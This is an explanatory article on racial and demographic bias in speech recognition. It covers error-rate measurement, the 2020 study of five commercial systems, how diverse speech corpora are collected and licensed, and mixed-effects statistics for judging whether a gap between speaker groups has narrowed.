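# Diversifying speech datasets to reduce speech recognition bias: what it achieves and where it falls short

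## Speech recognition and its unequal errors

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and talk to voice assistants, and doctors use it to write up their notes. How well it works depends on who is speaking. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that found higher error rates for children, elderly people, people from poorer backgrounds and speakers of stigmatized varieties of English. The studies also found higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers in the United States.

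Developers usually try to reduce these unequal errors by diversifying the training corpus, the collection of recordings and transcripts from which a system learns. They record people whose speech was missing or scarce in the corpus, transcribe the recordings, and train on the broader collection. Judging this remedy requires knowing how a recognizer learns from a corpus and how researchers measure the difference in errors between two groups of speakers.

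### How a recognizer learns

In the basic method, each training example is a recording paired with a correct transcript. Software cuts the recording into very short slices and computes how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A neural network uses these measurements to assign probabilities to possible letters or pieces of words. A formula called the loss compares those probabilities with the transcript, and its value is high when the network gave a low probability to what the person said. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process on more examples an enormous number of times. The network is given no pronunciation rules, so it learns how "cold" sounds from recordings of people saying "cold" or something like it.

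Older speech recognition systems have three parts. An acoustic model, trained on audio, relates sounds to the consonants and vowels of the language; a pronunciation dictionary links those to words; and a language model, trained on text, estimates which word is likely to come next. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers have largely replaced these systems with single networks trained end to end. In one common design, an encoder turns the audio into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, using both the audio and the text it has written so far. The decoder learns an implicit language model from the transcripts used in training.

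Transcribing speech is slow and expensive, so most developers now pretrain a system on a large general collection, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen one. In wav2vec 2.0, an influential 2020 system, pretraining needs no transcripts. The program hides random stretches of a recording and trains the network to pick the correct representation of each stretch from a set of wrong ones. This teaches the network much about the structure of speech, and fine-tuning on transcribed recordings then teaches it to write words. Tabrej and colleagues report that after pretraining on 53,000 hours of audio, the system needed as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech to achieve strong results on LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it, whatever their quality.

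Current systems combine these methods at a larger scale. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder trained first on unlabelled speech and then on transcribed speech. Alibaba connected it to a language model and trained the two together on about 20 million hours of data, then on about one million hours of higher-quality data balanced across languages and Chinese dialects, before fine-tuning. The developers also ran a second recognizer on the smaller dataset and removed recordings where its output differed from the existing transcript by more than 30%. Such a filter removes bad transcripts, but it may also remove good transcripts of people whose speech the second recognizer transcribes poorly.

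Diversification can enter at any of these stages, and there is reason to expect it to help because a network learns to rely on pronunciations that are common in its training data. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes how many speakers shorten a cluster of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". A network whose training speakers nearly always pronounced the final consonant has learned to rely on it, and may assign a higher probability to "coal" when given "col'". A few examples of the shortened form in a huge corpus may not change this much, because training lowers the average loss over all recordings, and a group that supplies one recording in a hundred has little weight in the average. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues,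 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes this pull toward the majority as a built-in property of the standard training objective.

Speech can also differ from the training data in style. Mojarad and Tang used a standard recognizer, trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, to transcribe informal interviews with African American speakers, but the output was too poor to use. They switched to systems trained on podcasts and YouTube videos as well as audiobooks. Because the interviews differed from LibriSpeech in both dialect and speaking style, the failed trial does not show how much each difference contributed to the errors.

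### Counting errors and measuring a gap

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the system's output with a correct transcript made by a person, the reference, and counts three kinds of mistake:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (words left out), I the number of insertions (words nobody said), and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says "she left the cold milk on the table" and the recognizer writes "she left the coal milk on table today".

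| Reference | she | left | the | cold | milk | on | the | table | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | left | the | coal | milk | on | – | table | today |
| Error | | | | S | | | D | | I |

There is one mistake of each kind and the reference has eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Insertions add to the numerator but not to N, so the rate can exceed 100%. The formula also gives every word the same weight, so omitting "the" counts as much as replacing "cold" with "coal", though only the second changes the meaning.

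There are two common ways to compare the WERs of two groups. The absolute gap is the difference in percentage points. The relative gap is the higher rate divided by the lower rate, minus one. If one group has a WER of 20% and another has 10%, the absolute gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 100%. If an improved system lowers the rates to 12% and 6%, the absolute gap shrinks to 6 points, but the relative gap stays at 100% because the first group's WER is still twice the second's. If the rates instead fell to 14% and 6%, the absolute gap would narrow to 8 points, but the relative gap would grow to 133%.

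Both measures are valid. A person correcting a transcript by hand cares about the number of wrong words, so the fall from 20% to 12% is real progress for them. The relative gap shows whether the two groups' error rates fell in proportion. Reporting only one measure can make the same change look like success or stagnation, and neither shows how high the error rates are. Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap does not imply fairness if the system does badly for everybody.

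Real systems do produce such mixed results. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recognizer on about 430 hours of speech by native adults. On read speech, its WER was 9.5% for speakers similar to those in the training data, 21.5% for native teenagers, 27.7% for older adults, 41.6% for children, 52.2% for non-native teenagers and 57.2% for non-native adults. The researchers then added artificial variety to the training recordings by changing their speed and masking parts of the signal. This lowered the WER on read speech for every group except non-native adults, and the average across the last five groups fell from 40.0% to 37.2%. Yet the average absolute gap between native teenagers, the best recognized of the five, and the other four groups rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6 points, and the relative gap rose from 108% to 128%.

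### The 2020 study of five commercial systems

Diversification became the prominent remedy after Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* in March 2020. They tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of the long, informal conversations that linguists record to study ordinary talk. Its speakers use African American English (AAE), a variety with its own systematic pronunciation and grammar, to differing degrees. Mojarad and Tang count eight parts, 222 primary speakers and about 159.5 hours of speech in the current corpus. The oldest recordings were made in Detroit in 1966 and the newest in Valdosta, Georgia, between 2017 and 2019. The transcribers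 keep the grammar as spoken but use standard spelling however a word is pronounced. If a speaker says "she happy", a recognizer that writes "she is happy" is therefore scored as making an insertion error, but if a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes'", the correct output is "test".

Speakers in CORAAL may shift toward standard forms with an interviewer they do not know, so *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer was close to the speaker. CORAAL is also used as training data. *GC-LoRA* (2026), a study of an efficient fine-tuning method, trains on 137 hours of it and holds out 13 hours from Rochester and 12 from Valdosta for development and testing. Anyone who tests a recent model on CORAAL needs to check whether the model was trained on the same recordings.

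The Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' study came from Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The white speakers came from Voices of California, a similar set of interviews, in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They then matched snippets from Black and white speakers by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the audio, so that differences in these would not be mistaken for racial ones. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, a total of 19.8 hours across both groups.

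Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 84% higher for Black speakers (0.35) than for white speakers (0.19). All five systems had a large gap. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with a WER of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

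Error rates for Black speakers also varied by place. The median was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington but only 0.20 in Rochester, close to the figures for white speakers in California. A linguist counted AAE features in a sample of 150 snippets and found the fewest per word in Rochester and the most in Princeville. This fits the view that the systems have trouble with AAE features, which some Black speakers use more than others. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only 13 speakers from Rochester, and the habits of a few of them could account for the result.

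### Tracing the gap to the acoustic model

Koenecke and colleagues considered two possible causes of the unequal errors. The language models might have failed because Black speakers used words or grammar that the models treated as unlikely, or the acoustic models might have failed because the same words sounded different when Black speakers said them.

To check vocabulary, the researchers listed every word each system produced in the test and found that these lists covered 98 to 99% of the words spoken by either group. To check word order, they used public language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, because they couldn't inspect the companies' own. They computed each transcript's perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each word, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The Black speakers' transcripts had lower perplexity, 45 against 55 with GPT-2, and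 so should have been slightly easier for the systems. Particular AAE constructions were less predictable, however. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers attributed the lower overall figure at least partly to a smaller range of distinct words in the Black speakers' snippets.

The most direct evidence came from 206 matched utterances in the transcripts, phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. Because the wording was identical, differences in vocabulary or grammar within the phrase cannot explain a difference in errors.

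| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 16 points | 133% |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 11 points | 110% |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 6 points | 55% |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10 points | 125% |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 points | 86% |

The researchers concluded that the gap arises mainly in the acoustic models, from differences in pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, and they described it as equally large on the identical phrases. This is true of the relative gap, which averages about 100% on those phrases and 84% on the full snippets. The absolute gap is smaller on the identical phrases, at about 10 points compared with 16. Short phrases made of common words are presumably easier for any recognizer, which would lower both groups' error rates, but wording may also contribute to the gap on the longer snippets.

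Matching the wording also doesn't control for differences between the recordings. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. The researchers thought these differences were unlikely to affect the main results, but called for a test of Black and white speakers from the same region. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested speakers from Washington State, who all read word lists aloud. Across the 2022 versions of four systems, the mean error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. This gap is in the same direction as the earlier one, but each group had only four speakers.

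### The assumption behind the remedy

Koenecke and colleagues wrote that the likely cause of the acoustic problem was "insufficient audio data from black speakers" in training. They proposed that developers collect more speech in AAE and other nonstandard varieties, including regional and non-native accents, and regularly publish their progress.

The proposal assumes that missing data causes the errors, and many later writers treat this as established. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how users experience these errors, attributes the disparities "primarily" to imbalances in training data. The idea is plausible, since AAE is scarce in the major speech corpora. But the 2020 study inferred the cause from the pattern of errors. An acoustic model can do worse on a group because it had too few examples, because the group's recordings are noisier, or because of how engineers built the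 system. Lin and colleagues count underrepresentation among the primary sources of bias but hold that a system's fairness is "not reducible to its training data alone". One of their examples is the rule a recognizer uses to decide that a speaker has finished, which can cut off people who stutter or take long pauses.

The assumption also implies several predictions, some of which could hold while others fail. Adding recordings from an underrepresented group should lower that group's WER. The same recordings may also help other groups, so the gap narrows only if the underrepresented group improves more than they do. If missing data were the whole explanation, groups with equal shares of the training data would have equal error rates, other things being equal.

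Growth in training data has not consistently narrowed the gap between accents. Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight test sets, and found a statistically significant decline over time in the gap between standard and minority accents on only two of them. This counts against relying on size, but larger datasets are not necessarily more varied, so it leaves open whether diversification would help. A direct test would train the same model with and without the added recordings and compare the two versions on speakers absent from both training sets. The 2020 study compared groups of people using fixed systems, so it can establish that a gap exists but not how new data would change it.

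## How broader speech corpora are made

The makers of a speech corpus choose groups, find speakers, give them something to say, record and transcribe it, label the speakers and decide who may use the corpus. A group can be left out or misrepresented at any of these steps, and the total number of hours does not show this. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) reviews 220 speech datasets and proposes questions that the makers of a corpus should answer publicly. Fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only 3% included non-binary speakers.

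### Choosing and recruiting speakers

Some projects start from one neglected group, as the Speech Accessibility Project does with people whose disabilities affect their speech. Others try to cover a country. In *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) describe about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages, which they picked to represent the country's main language families. For Kalenjin, they recorded two dialect groupings that account for an estimated 60 to 70% of speakers, and in several languages they favoured the dialects used in radio and news broadcasts because more people understand them. The Maasai recordings are 97% Maasai dialect and 3% Samburu. A project can therefore include a neglected language and still leave out most of its less prominent dialects. Lin and colleagues find that speech corpora generally favour prestigious varieties, and attribute this to the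 belief that one form of a language is the correct one.

Who represents the chosen group then depends on recruitment. The Kenyan team set quotas requiring half the speakers to be women and at least 15% to come from each of five age bands, the oldest starting at 60. Local organizers, often respected figures in their communities, found the speakers. The quotas implied that at least 45% of contributors would be over 40, but only 5.2% were known to be. Age was not recorded for 39.5% of contributors, but even among the rest, less than 9% were over 40. Nearly two thirds of all contributors had some tertiary education. The recording app did not work reliably on older budget phones, which excluded some people who could not afford better ones. Many participants were also uneasy about giving their phone and identity card numbers.

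*The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, The NaijaVoices Community and colleagues, 2025) describes a Nigerian project that gave speakers more in-person help. The project trained local facilitators, who found speakers of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba and guided each one through the recording. They reached more than 5,000 people in three months. Their help meant that an unfamiliar app was no longer an obstacle, but it did not bring in many older speakers. Only 8.4% were 30 or over, and about a quarter were between 6 and 17. The dataset card nonetheless describes a "balanced age-range distribution", so a developer hoping to improve recognition for older Nigerians needs to check the counts.

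### Giving speakers something to say

Reading aloud is the cheapest method because the transcript already exists. However, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues note that people tend to articulate more tensely and formally when reading than in conversation. The text also determines the grammar. A speaker of AAE who reads "she is happy" provides a pronunciation of those words but no example of "she happy", so a recognizer can learn only part of a dialect from read speech.

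A second method is to describe a situation and let people choose their own words. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), Veliche, Huang and colleagues asked participants how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. They avoided written commands because people reading aloud pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce unfamiliar names.

To collect longer spontaneous speech, the Kenyan team showed people photographs or open questions and let them talk for up to 90 seconds. These recordings contain hesitations, dialect forms and switches between languages that the scripted ones mostly lack. They are also harder to use. Validators rejected 6 to 17% of them, depending on the language, compared with roughly 1.5 to 5% of the scripted recordings.

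Even when speaking spontaneously, speakers of AAE may shift toward standard forms with a machine, as some do with an unfamiliar interviewer. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, writes that Black users change how they speak so that Google's voice products will understand them. Recordings from those products therefore contain little natural AAE, even when Google uses software to search for it. A company that relied on its own users' recordings could collect many Black voices and still have very little of the dialect its system fails on.

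### Recording and transcribing

The Kenyan app measured background noise before each recording and required a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels, meaning speech with roughly 10,000 times the power of the noise. Reviewers then listened to the recordings and attributed 51% of rejections to generally poor quality, 30.5% to background noise, 9.4% to long pauses or slow speech, and 9% to unclear or quiet speech. Such rules produce clean audio, but they affect some groups more than others. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that noise levels are higher where more people are poor or unemployed, so a strict noise filter may remove more of those people's recordings. Rejecting slow speech could exclude older people and people with speech disabilities, whom a broader corpus is often meant to include.

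Keeping poor recordings can confound comparisons between groups. If one group records on cheap phones and another on good headsets, a recognizer may do worse on the first group because of its phones, and the result will look like a difference in accent. Lin and colleagues describe the recording channel as a stand-in for demographic group. Giving everyone the same equipment does not fully solve this, because telephone networks compress calls in ways that degrade women's speech more than men's. A sensible precaution is to record every group under the same range of conditions and note the device used for each recording.

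Transcribers then have to decide how closely to follow the speech. The guidelines for *VAANI* (2026), an Indian corpus, require them to keep "gonna", repeated words, filler sounds and stutters as spoken. Other guidelines allow light editing. Both approaches are reasonable, but the choice matters more for dialects whose grammar many people were taught at school to regard as wrong.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares six transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL. Linguists familiar with AAE made one, professional transcribers made three and speech recognizers made two. AAE grammar was the largest identified category of disagreement after filler words and false starts. Rev, one of the transcription companies, asks in its style guide for English grammar conventions but also for "the integrity of what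 was spoken". A transcriber who hears "she happy" can add "is" to follow the first instruction or leave the sentence alone to follow the second. Rev's speech recognizer was trained on transcripts made under this guide, and its output was closer to the Rev transcribers' work than to the other transcripts. The researchers suspect that both the transcribers and the software tend to standardize AAE, although the pattern of differences was not entirely consistent.

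If a developer diversifies a dataset by adding hundreds of hours of AAE with "corrected" transcripts, the network may learn the pronunciations but also learn to insert words that nobody said. If the test transcripts contain the same corrections, these insertions will count as correct.

### Labels and consent

To compare groups, researchers need to know which group each speaker belongs to. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues favour letting people describe themselves, because a wrong label can hurt the person and distort the comparison. The available categories also matter, because if a form lists only "United States English", the results can't identify speakers of African American English.

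The details that make a corpus useful for studying bias also make its speakers easier to identify. A recording labelled with a person's age, home town and diagnosis could harm that person if a future employer or insurer recognized the voice, so Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues want speakers to consent to the release of these details as well as to the recording. Emezue and colleagues publish only each speaker's age range and gender. This protects speakers but prevents outsiders from checking how well a recognizer handles particular regional accents within Igbo, Hausa or Yoruba.

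### Common Voice

Volunteers for Common Voice, a Mozilla project, read sentences aloud online, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), the project had collected 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages by December 2025, about two thirds of it validated. Release 26.0 added 598 hours, and about a quarter of its read recordings still needed checking.

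The English part is described in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026): 3,766 hours, of which 2,752 are validated, from 99,724 speakers. About 93% of the sentences come from Wikipedia. These are some of the accents that speakers reported:

| Accent label | Share of clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.2% | 10,918 | 52 |
| England | 7.9% | 3,419 | 59 |
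| India and South Asia | 5.9% | 3,011 | 51 |
| Canada | 3.8% | 1,214 | 81 |
| Australia | 2.7% | 941 | 74 |
| Scotland | 2.6% | 267 | 255 |
| Southern Africa | 2.3% | 429 | 140 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | under 0.1% | 74 | 16 |

Scotland has almost as many clips as Australia but fewer than a third as many speakers, so its share depends on a small number of very active volunteers. The imbalance is larger in Spanish, where 1,379 people with a Mexican accent make up 5.1% of the speakers but supply 52.4% of the clips, according to Mozilla Common Voice's datasheet. The West Indian recordings in English total less than two hours, assuming clips of average length.

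Accent labels cover about 58% of English clips but only 23% of speakers, and more than three quarters of speakers give neither age nor gender. Among volunteers who stated a gender, men supplied more than twice as many clips as women. The corpus has no label for AAE, so a Black speaker from rural North Carolina and a white speaker from Sacramento would both come under "United States English", and researchers can't tell from the labels how much AAE the corpus contains.

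The strength of the volunteer model is that a corpus can grow quickly. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, found that the Pashto recordings grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in December 2025. Only 976 of those hours are validated, and the growth is nearly all in read speech. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) has 18 hours of spontaneous English from 596 people.

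### Fair-Speech

Veliche and colleagues at Meta built Fair-Speech for the narrower purpose of showing how existing recognizers perform on different groups in the United States. They paid 593 people to record voice commands on their phones and collected about 26,500 recordings, averaging 7.4 seconds each. The recordings total about 54 hours, roughly 1% of the size of Common Voice's English collection.

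Fair-Speech labels its recordings with each speaker's self-reported age band, gender, ethnicity, household or personal income band and first language. The 180 Black speakers are the largest ethnic group, followed by 124 white and 105 Native American speakers, so groups that are scarce in most corpora are well represented. Only 17 speakers are Middle Eastern or North African, and only 41 are in the highest income band, which the corpus confusingly files under "geographic variation". The researchers left out people over 65 and non-binary people because too few took part. Men supplied many more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, so comparisons by ethnicity partly reflect gender.

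Meta took unusual care over the transcripts, since any mistake in them counts against the recognizer. Outside companies transcribed each recording repeatedly until three versions agreed, and Meta's linguists settled the 10% of recordings that never reached agreement. After further audits, an expert checked 200 recordings and found a word error rate of 1.47% in the transcripts. The user agreement forbids users from training software to guess a speaker's ethnicity or other labels from the voice.

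### Project Elevate Black Voices

Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced Project Elevate Black Voices in September 2023. The project aimed to record AAE as people speak it when they are not adjusting their speech for a machine. Google paid for the project and supplied the technical infrastructure. Howard recruited the speakers, managed the transcription and kept ownership of the recordings. Heldreth cites trust as a reason for this arrangement, because earlier collections from underrepresented groups had gone through outside contractors who did not always know the culture.

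The Howard researchers held events in several cities where local Black panelists discussed technology and took questions about privacy. The researchers ended each event by inviting people to join a three-week recording programme. Howard University reports that the programme produced 600 hours of speech from speakers in 32 states. Washingtonian reported in August 2025 that more than 530 participants were each paid up to $599 to answer questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and that a Black-owned company transcribed their answers.

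The result is nearly four times the size of CORAAL and has more than twice as many speakers. It also covers many more places, so it might let researchers compare dialects across dozens of states. But few people can use Howard's recordings, whereas anyone can download CORAAL.

### Corpora for testing and corpora for training

Researchers use corpora such as Fair-Speech and Meta's Casual Conversations to compare a system's errors across groups of speakers. When Meta tested OpenAI's Whisper on Fair-Speech, the larger version had a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers. Such a result can embarrass a company into acting, but the gap remains until someone trains the system on other data or changes it in another way.

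Training on a new corpus can greatly reduce a model's errors. Emezue and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on NaijaVoices and tested it on FLEURS, a separate multilingual corpus. The model's WER fell from 171% to 39% on Hausa and from 154% to 80% on Yoruba. The original model could barely transcribe either language, so these results are weak evidence of how much similar training would improve recognition of a new accent of English.

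Recordings can be used to train or test a given model, but not both, because a model scores too well on speech it was trained on. Makers of training corpora therefore keep some speakers out of the training set. The Kenyan team assigns 85% of its data to training and divides the rest into three 5% portions for development and testing, with no speaker in more than one portion. It withholds the transcripts or recordings of the last portion from users.

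A corpus's size limits how developers can use it. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a Mozilla estimate that a working product needs about 10,000 validated hours in a language. They also cite findings that fine-tuning a pretrained model on fewer than 20 hours can considerably reduce errors. Fair-Speech is large enough for such fine-tuning, but a developer who trained on it could no longer use it as a test.

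### Who should control the recordings

Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, so anyone, including a company, can use them for free for any purpose, as long as they do not try to identify the speakers or host a copy elsewhere. Open access is useful because every developer needs the data if every recognizer is to work better on a neglected variety, and outside researchers need it to check developers' claims.

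*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) argues that open licences favour those who already have money and computers. Everyone gets the same permission, but a large foreign company can turn African speech into a product far more easily than a local one can, and it owes the speakers nothing. The paper considers closed commercial datasets no better, because local developers can't afford them and no one can check their contents. Its alternative, the Esethu licence, lets researchers and African companies use a corpus for free. Companies from elsewhere pay, and a local partner must spend the money on more recordings in the same language. The paper cites the Nwulite Obodo data licence and the Māori Kaitiakitanga licence as models.

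Howard's reasons are similar. The university wants to prevent uses that would compromise participants' privacy and to make sure Black communities benefit. It opened the first version only to historically Black colleges and universities and said it would consider others later. In August 2025, access was still limited to those institutions and Google.

This limits how much the corpus can help the people it is meant for. Koenecke and colleagues found large gaps in systems from Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft as well as Google. As long as the first four companies cannot train on Howard's recordings, AAE speakers who use their products gain nothing from the recordings. Community ownership has also, in this case, given a commercial advantage to the large company that paid for the work. That may have been the only way to get the work done, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that controlling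 its own data protects a community from corporate power.

Terms vary among other community-led collections. Two of the smallest, NaijaVoices' *Future-proofing Gbagyi* (2025) and *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* (2025), cover Nigerian languages with very little recorded speech.

| Corpus | Hours | Speakers | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE (five Kenyan languages) | 3,005 | 4,677 | Allowed with attribution, after an access request |
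| NaijaVoices (Igbo, Hausa, Yoruba) | 1,839 | 5,455 | Through a paid membership |
| Howard (AAE) | 600 | over 530 | Google only, as of August 2025 |
| Ibọnọ and Obolo | 11.3 | 20 | Not under the default licence |
| Esethu pilot (isiXhosa) | about 10 | 8 | Free for African companies; others pay |
| Gbagyi | 7.9 | not stated | Not under the default licence |

A corpus can be large despite restrictive terms, as NaijaVoices is, but the big collections all had outside funding. The Lacuna Fund paid for NaijaVoices, and the Gates Foundation paid for AfriVoices-KE. The Gates Foundation also supports African Next Voices, which has 9,000 hours in 18 languages, all open to developers, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta reports that it paid into a fund that helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice,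 and that it supported new NaijaVoices datasets in 11 languages.

Paying people fairly adds to the cost. The Kenyan project paid speakers about $16 for each validated hour and transcribers $38 an hour, both above the national minimum wage. If all 530 of Howard's participants had earned the maximum, they would have received about $317,000 in total, or more than $500 per hour of speech, not counting events or transcription. Wages differ greatly between the two countries, and Howard's participants gave three weeks of their time. At Howard's maximum rate, paying speakers for 10,000 hours would cost over $5 million.

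Rajab and colleagues hope that licence fees can replace some of this outside funding. They project that reinvested fees could expand their ten-hour isiXhosa corpus to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the cost of making the original corpus and grows by 20% a quarter. At the same cost per hour, that income would buy fewer than two additional hours in the year, so the forecast must depend on much higher income or much lower costs.

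Sometimes a corpus is not released at all. Rajab and colleagues recall an earlier project in which speakers of Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, helped write and translate more than 5,000 sentences. The team never released them because it could not find a licence that would benefit the people who made the data.

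## Telling whether a gap has closed

To find out whether broader training data narrowed the gap between two groups, a developer runs the old and new versions of a recognizer on a test set and compares the groups' error rates for each version. But a test set includes only some members of each group, and testing other members would give a somewhat different gap. A fall from 10 points to 7 could therefore be a real improvement or due to chance in who was tested. Researchers judge this by estimating how much the gap would vary from one sample of people to another. For speech, the most common method greatly underestimates this variation.

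### Why recordings are not independent evidence

One person may supply fifty of the recordings in a test, with much the same accent, voice and microphone in each. If the recognizer does badly on the first ten, it will probably do badly on the other forty, so a researcher learns little more about the group from those forty. The common method still counts each recording as a separate observation, as if each came from a different person. The part of the error rate due to the individual speaker is called the speaker effect. If a group has only 20 people in the test, two who are unusually hard to transcribe can raise the whole group's error rate, however many hours the group recorded.

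### The mixed-effects Poisson model

In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) proposed a statistical model that includes this effect and predicts how many errors a recognizer will make on each recording.

The first term is the number of words. A recording with twice as many words gives twice as many chances for a mistake, so the expected number of errors is the number of words times the error rate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the simplest version of the model then gives each group its own rate:

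log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect

If one group has an error rate of 10% and another has 20%, their group effects are the natural logarithms of those rates, −2.30 and −1.61. The difference is 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2, so the second group's rate is twice the first's. The model therefore measures relative gaps, and a ratio of 2 is a relative gap of 100%.

Actual counts scatter around the expected number. Liu and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, a standard description of how counts of fairly rare events vary. If a recording has 0.5 expected errors, the distribution gives a 61% chance of no errors, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of more. It sets no upper limit on the count, which suits speech recognition because insertions can push the number of errors above the number of words. But it also assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and real error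 counts are often more scattered than that. One reason is that people differ, so the next term allows for it:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect + speaker effect

The model assumes that speaker effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's standard deviation from the data. If the standard deviation is 0.4, a speaker one standard deviation above the middle has about 1.5 times the typical error rate, and a speaker one below has about two thirds of the typical rate. Statisticians call these effects random because the speakers stand in for a larger population. The group effect is called fixed because the researcher wants to compare those particular groups. A model with both kinds of effect is called a mixed-effects model.

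The last term holds anything else that might affect errors:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect + speaker effect + covariates

Covariates in the regression can include the speaker's age, the level of background noise, and a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarizes the wording of what the person said. If a gap persists after the model adjusts for wording, the sound of the speech probably contributes to it. The 2020 study of five commercial systems made a similar check by matching identical phrases, a method that discards every recording without a match. A regression keeps all the recordings, but an embedding captures wording only roughly.

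To fit the model, software searches for the parameter values that make the observed error counts most probable. Speaker effects are not directly observable, so the calculation averages over the values each one could take. A likelihood ratio test then compares how well the model fits with and without the group effect.

### Simulations with no true gap

Liu and colleagues tested the mixed-effects model on simulated data in which both groups had the same underlying error rate, so any gap found was false. Each group had 5,000 ten-word recordings, a typical error rate of 5%, and either 100 or 500 speakers. They compared the model with the ordinary method, which computes the ratio of the two error rates and a 95% confidence interval that treats recordings as independent. They ran each setting 1,000 times and counted a gap as found if the interval excluded a ratio of 1. A sound method should find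 a false gap in about 5% of runs.

| Speakers per group | Standard deviation of speaker effects | False gaps, ordinary method | False gaps, mixed-effects model | Ordinary method, calculated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% | 38% |

The last column comes from a short calculation that shows why the ordinary method fails. Take the bottom row. Each group has 50,000 words and so about 2,500 errors. A Poisson count of 2,500 has a standard deviation of 50, or 2% of the count, and the variance of its logarithm is about 1/2500, or 0.0004. The speaker effects add their own variance, 0.4² = 0.16 for one person and 0.16/100 = 0.0016 for the average of 100 people. Since the comparison involves two groups, the total doubles:

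variance of the log ratio ≈ 2 × (1/2500 + 0.16/100) = 0.0040

The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root of this, about 0.063. The ordinary method leaves out the speakers and gives √(2/2500), about 0.028. A test based on it therefore finds a gap whenever the log ratio is more than 1.96 × 0.028 = 0.055 from zero, a difference of about 6% between the error rates. With a true standard error of 0.063, chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about 38% of tests.

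More recordings from the same people hardly help. Ten times as many would reduce the true standard error only from 0.063 to 0.057, because the speaker term stays at 0.0016. They would also make the ordinary method worse, since the standard error it calculates would shrink to 0.009 and it would produce a false gap about three quarters of the time. Spreading the original 5,000 recordings over 1,000 people per group would reduce the true standard error to 0.033.

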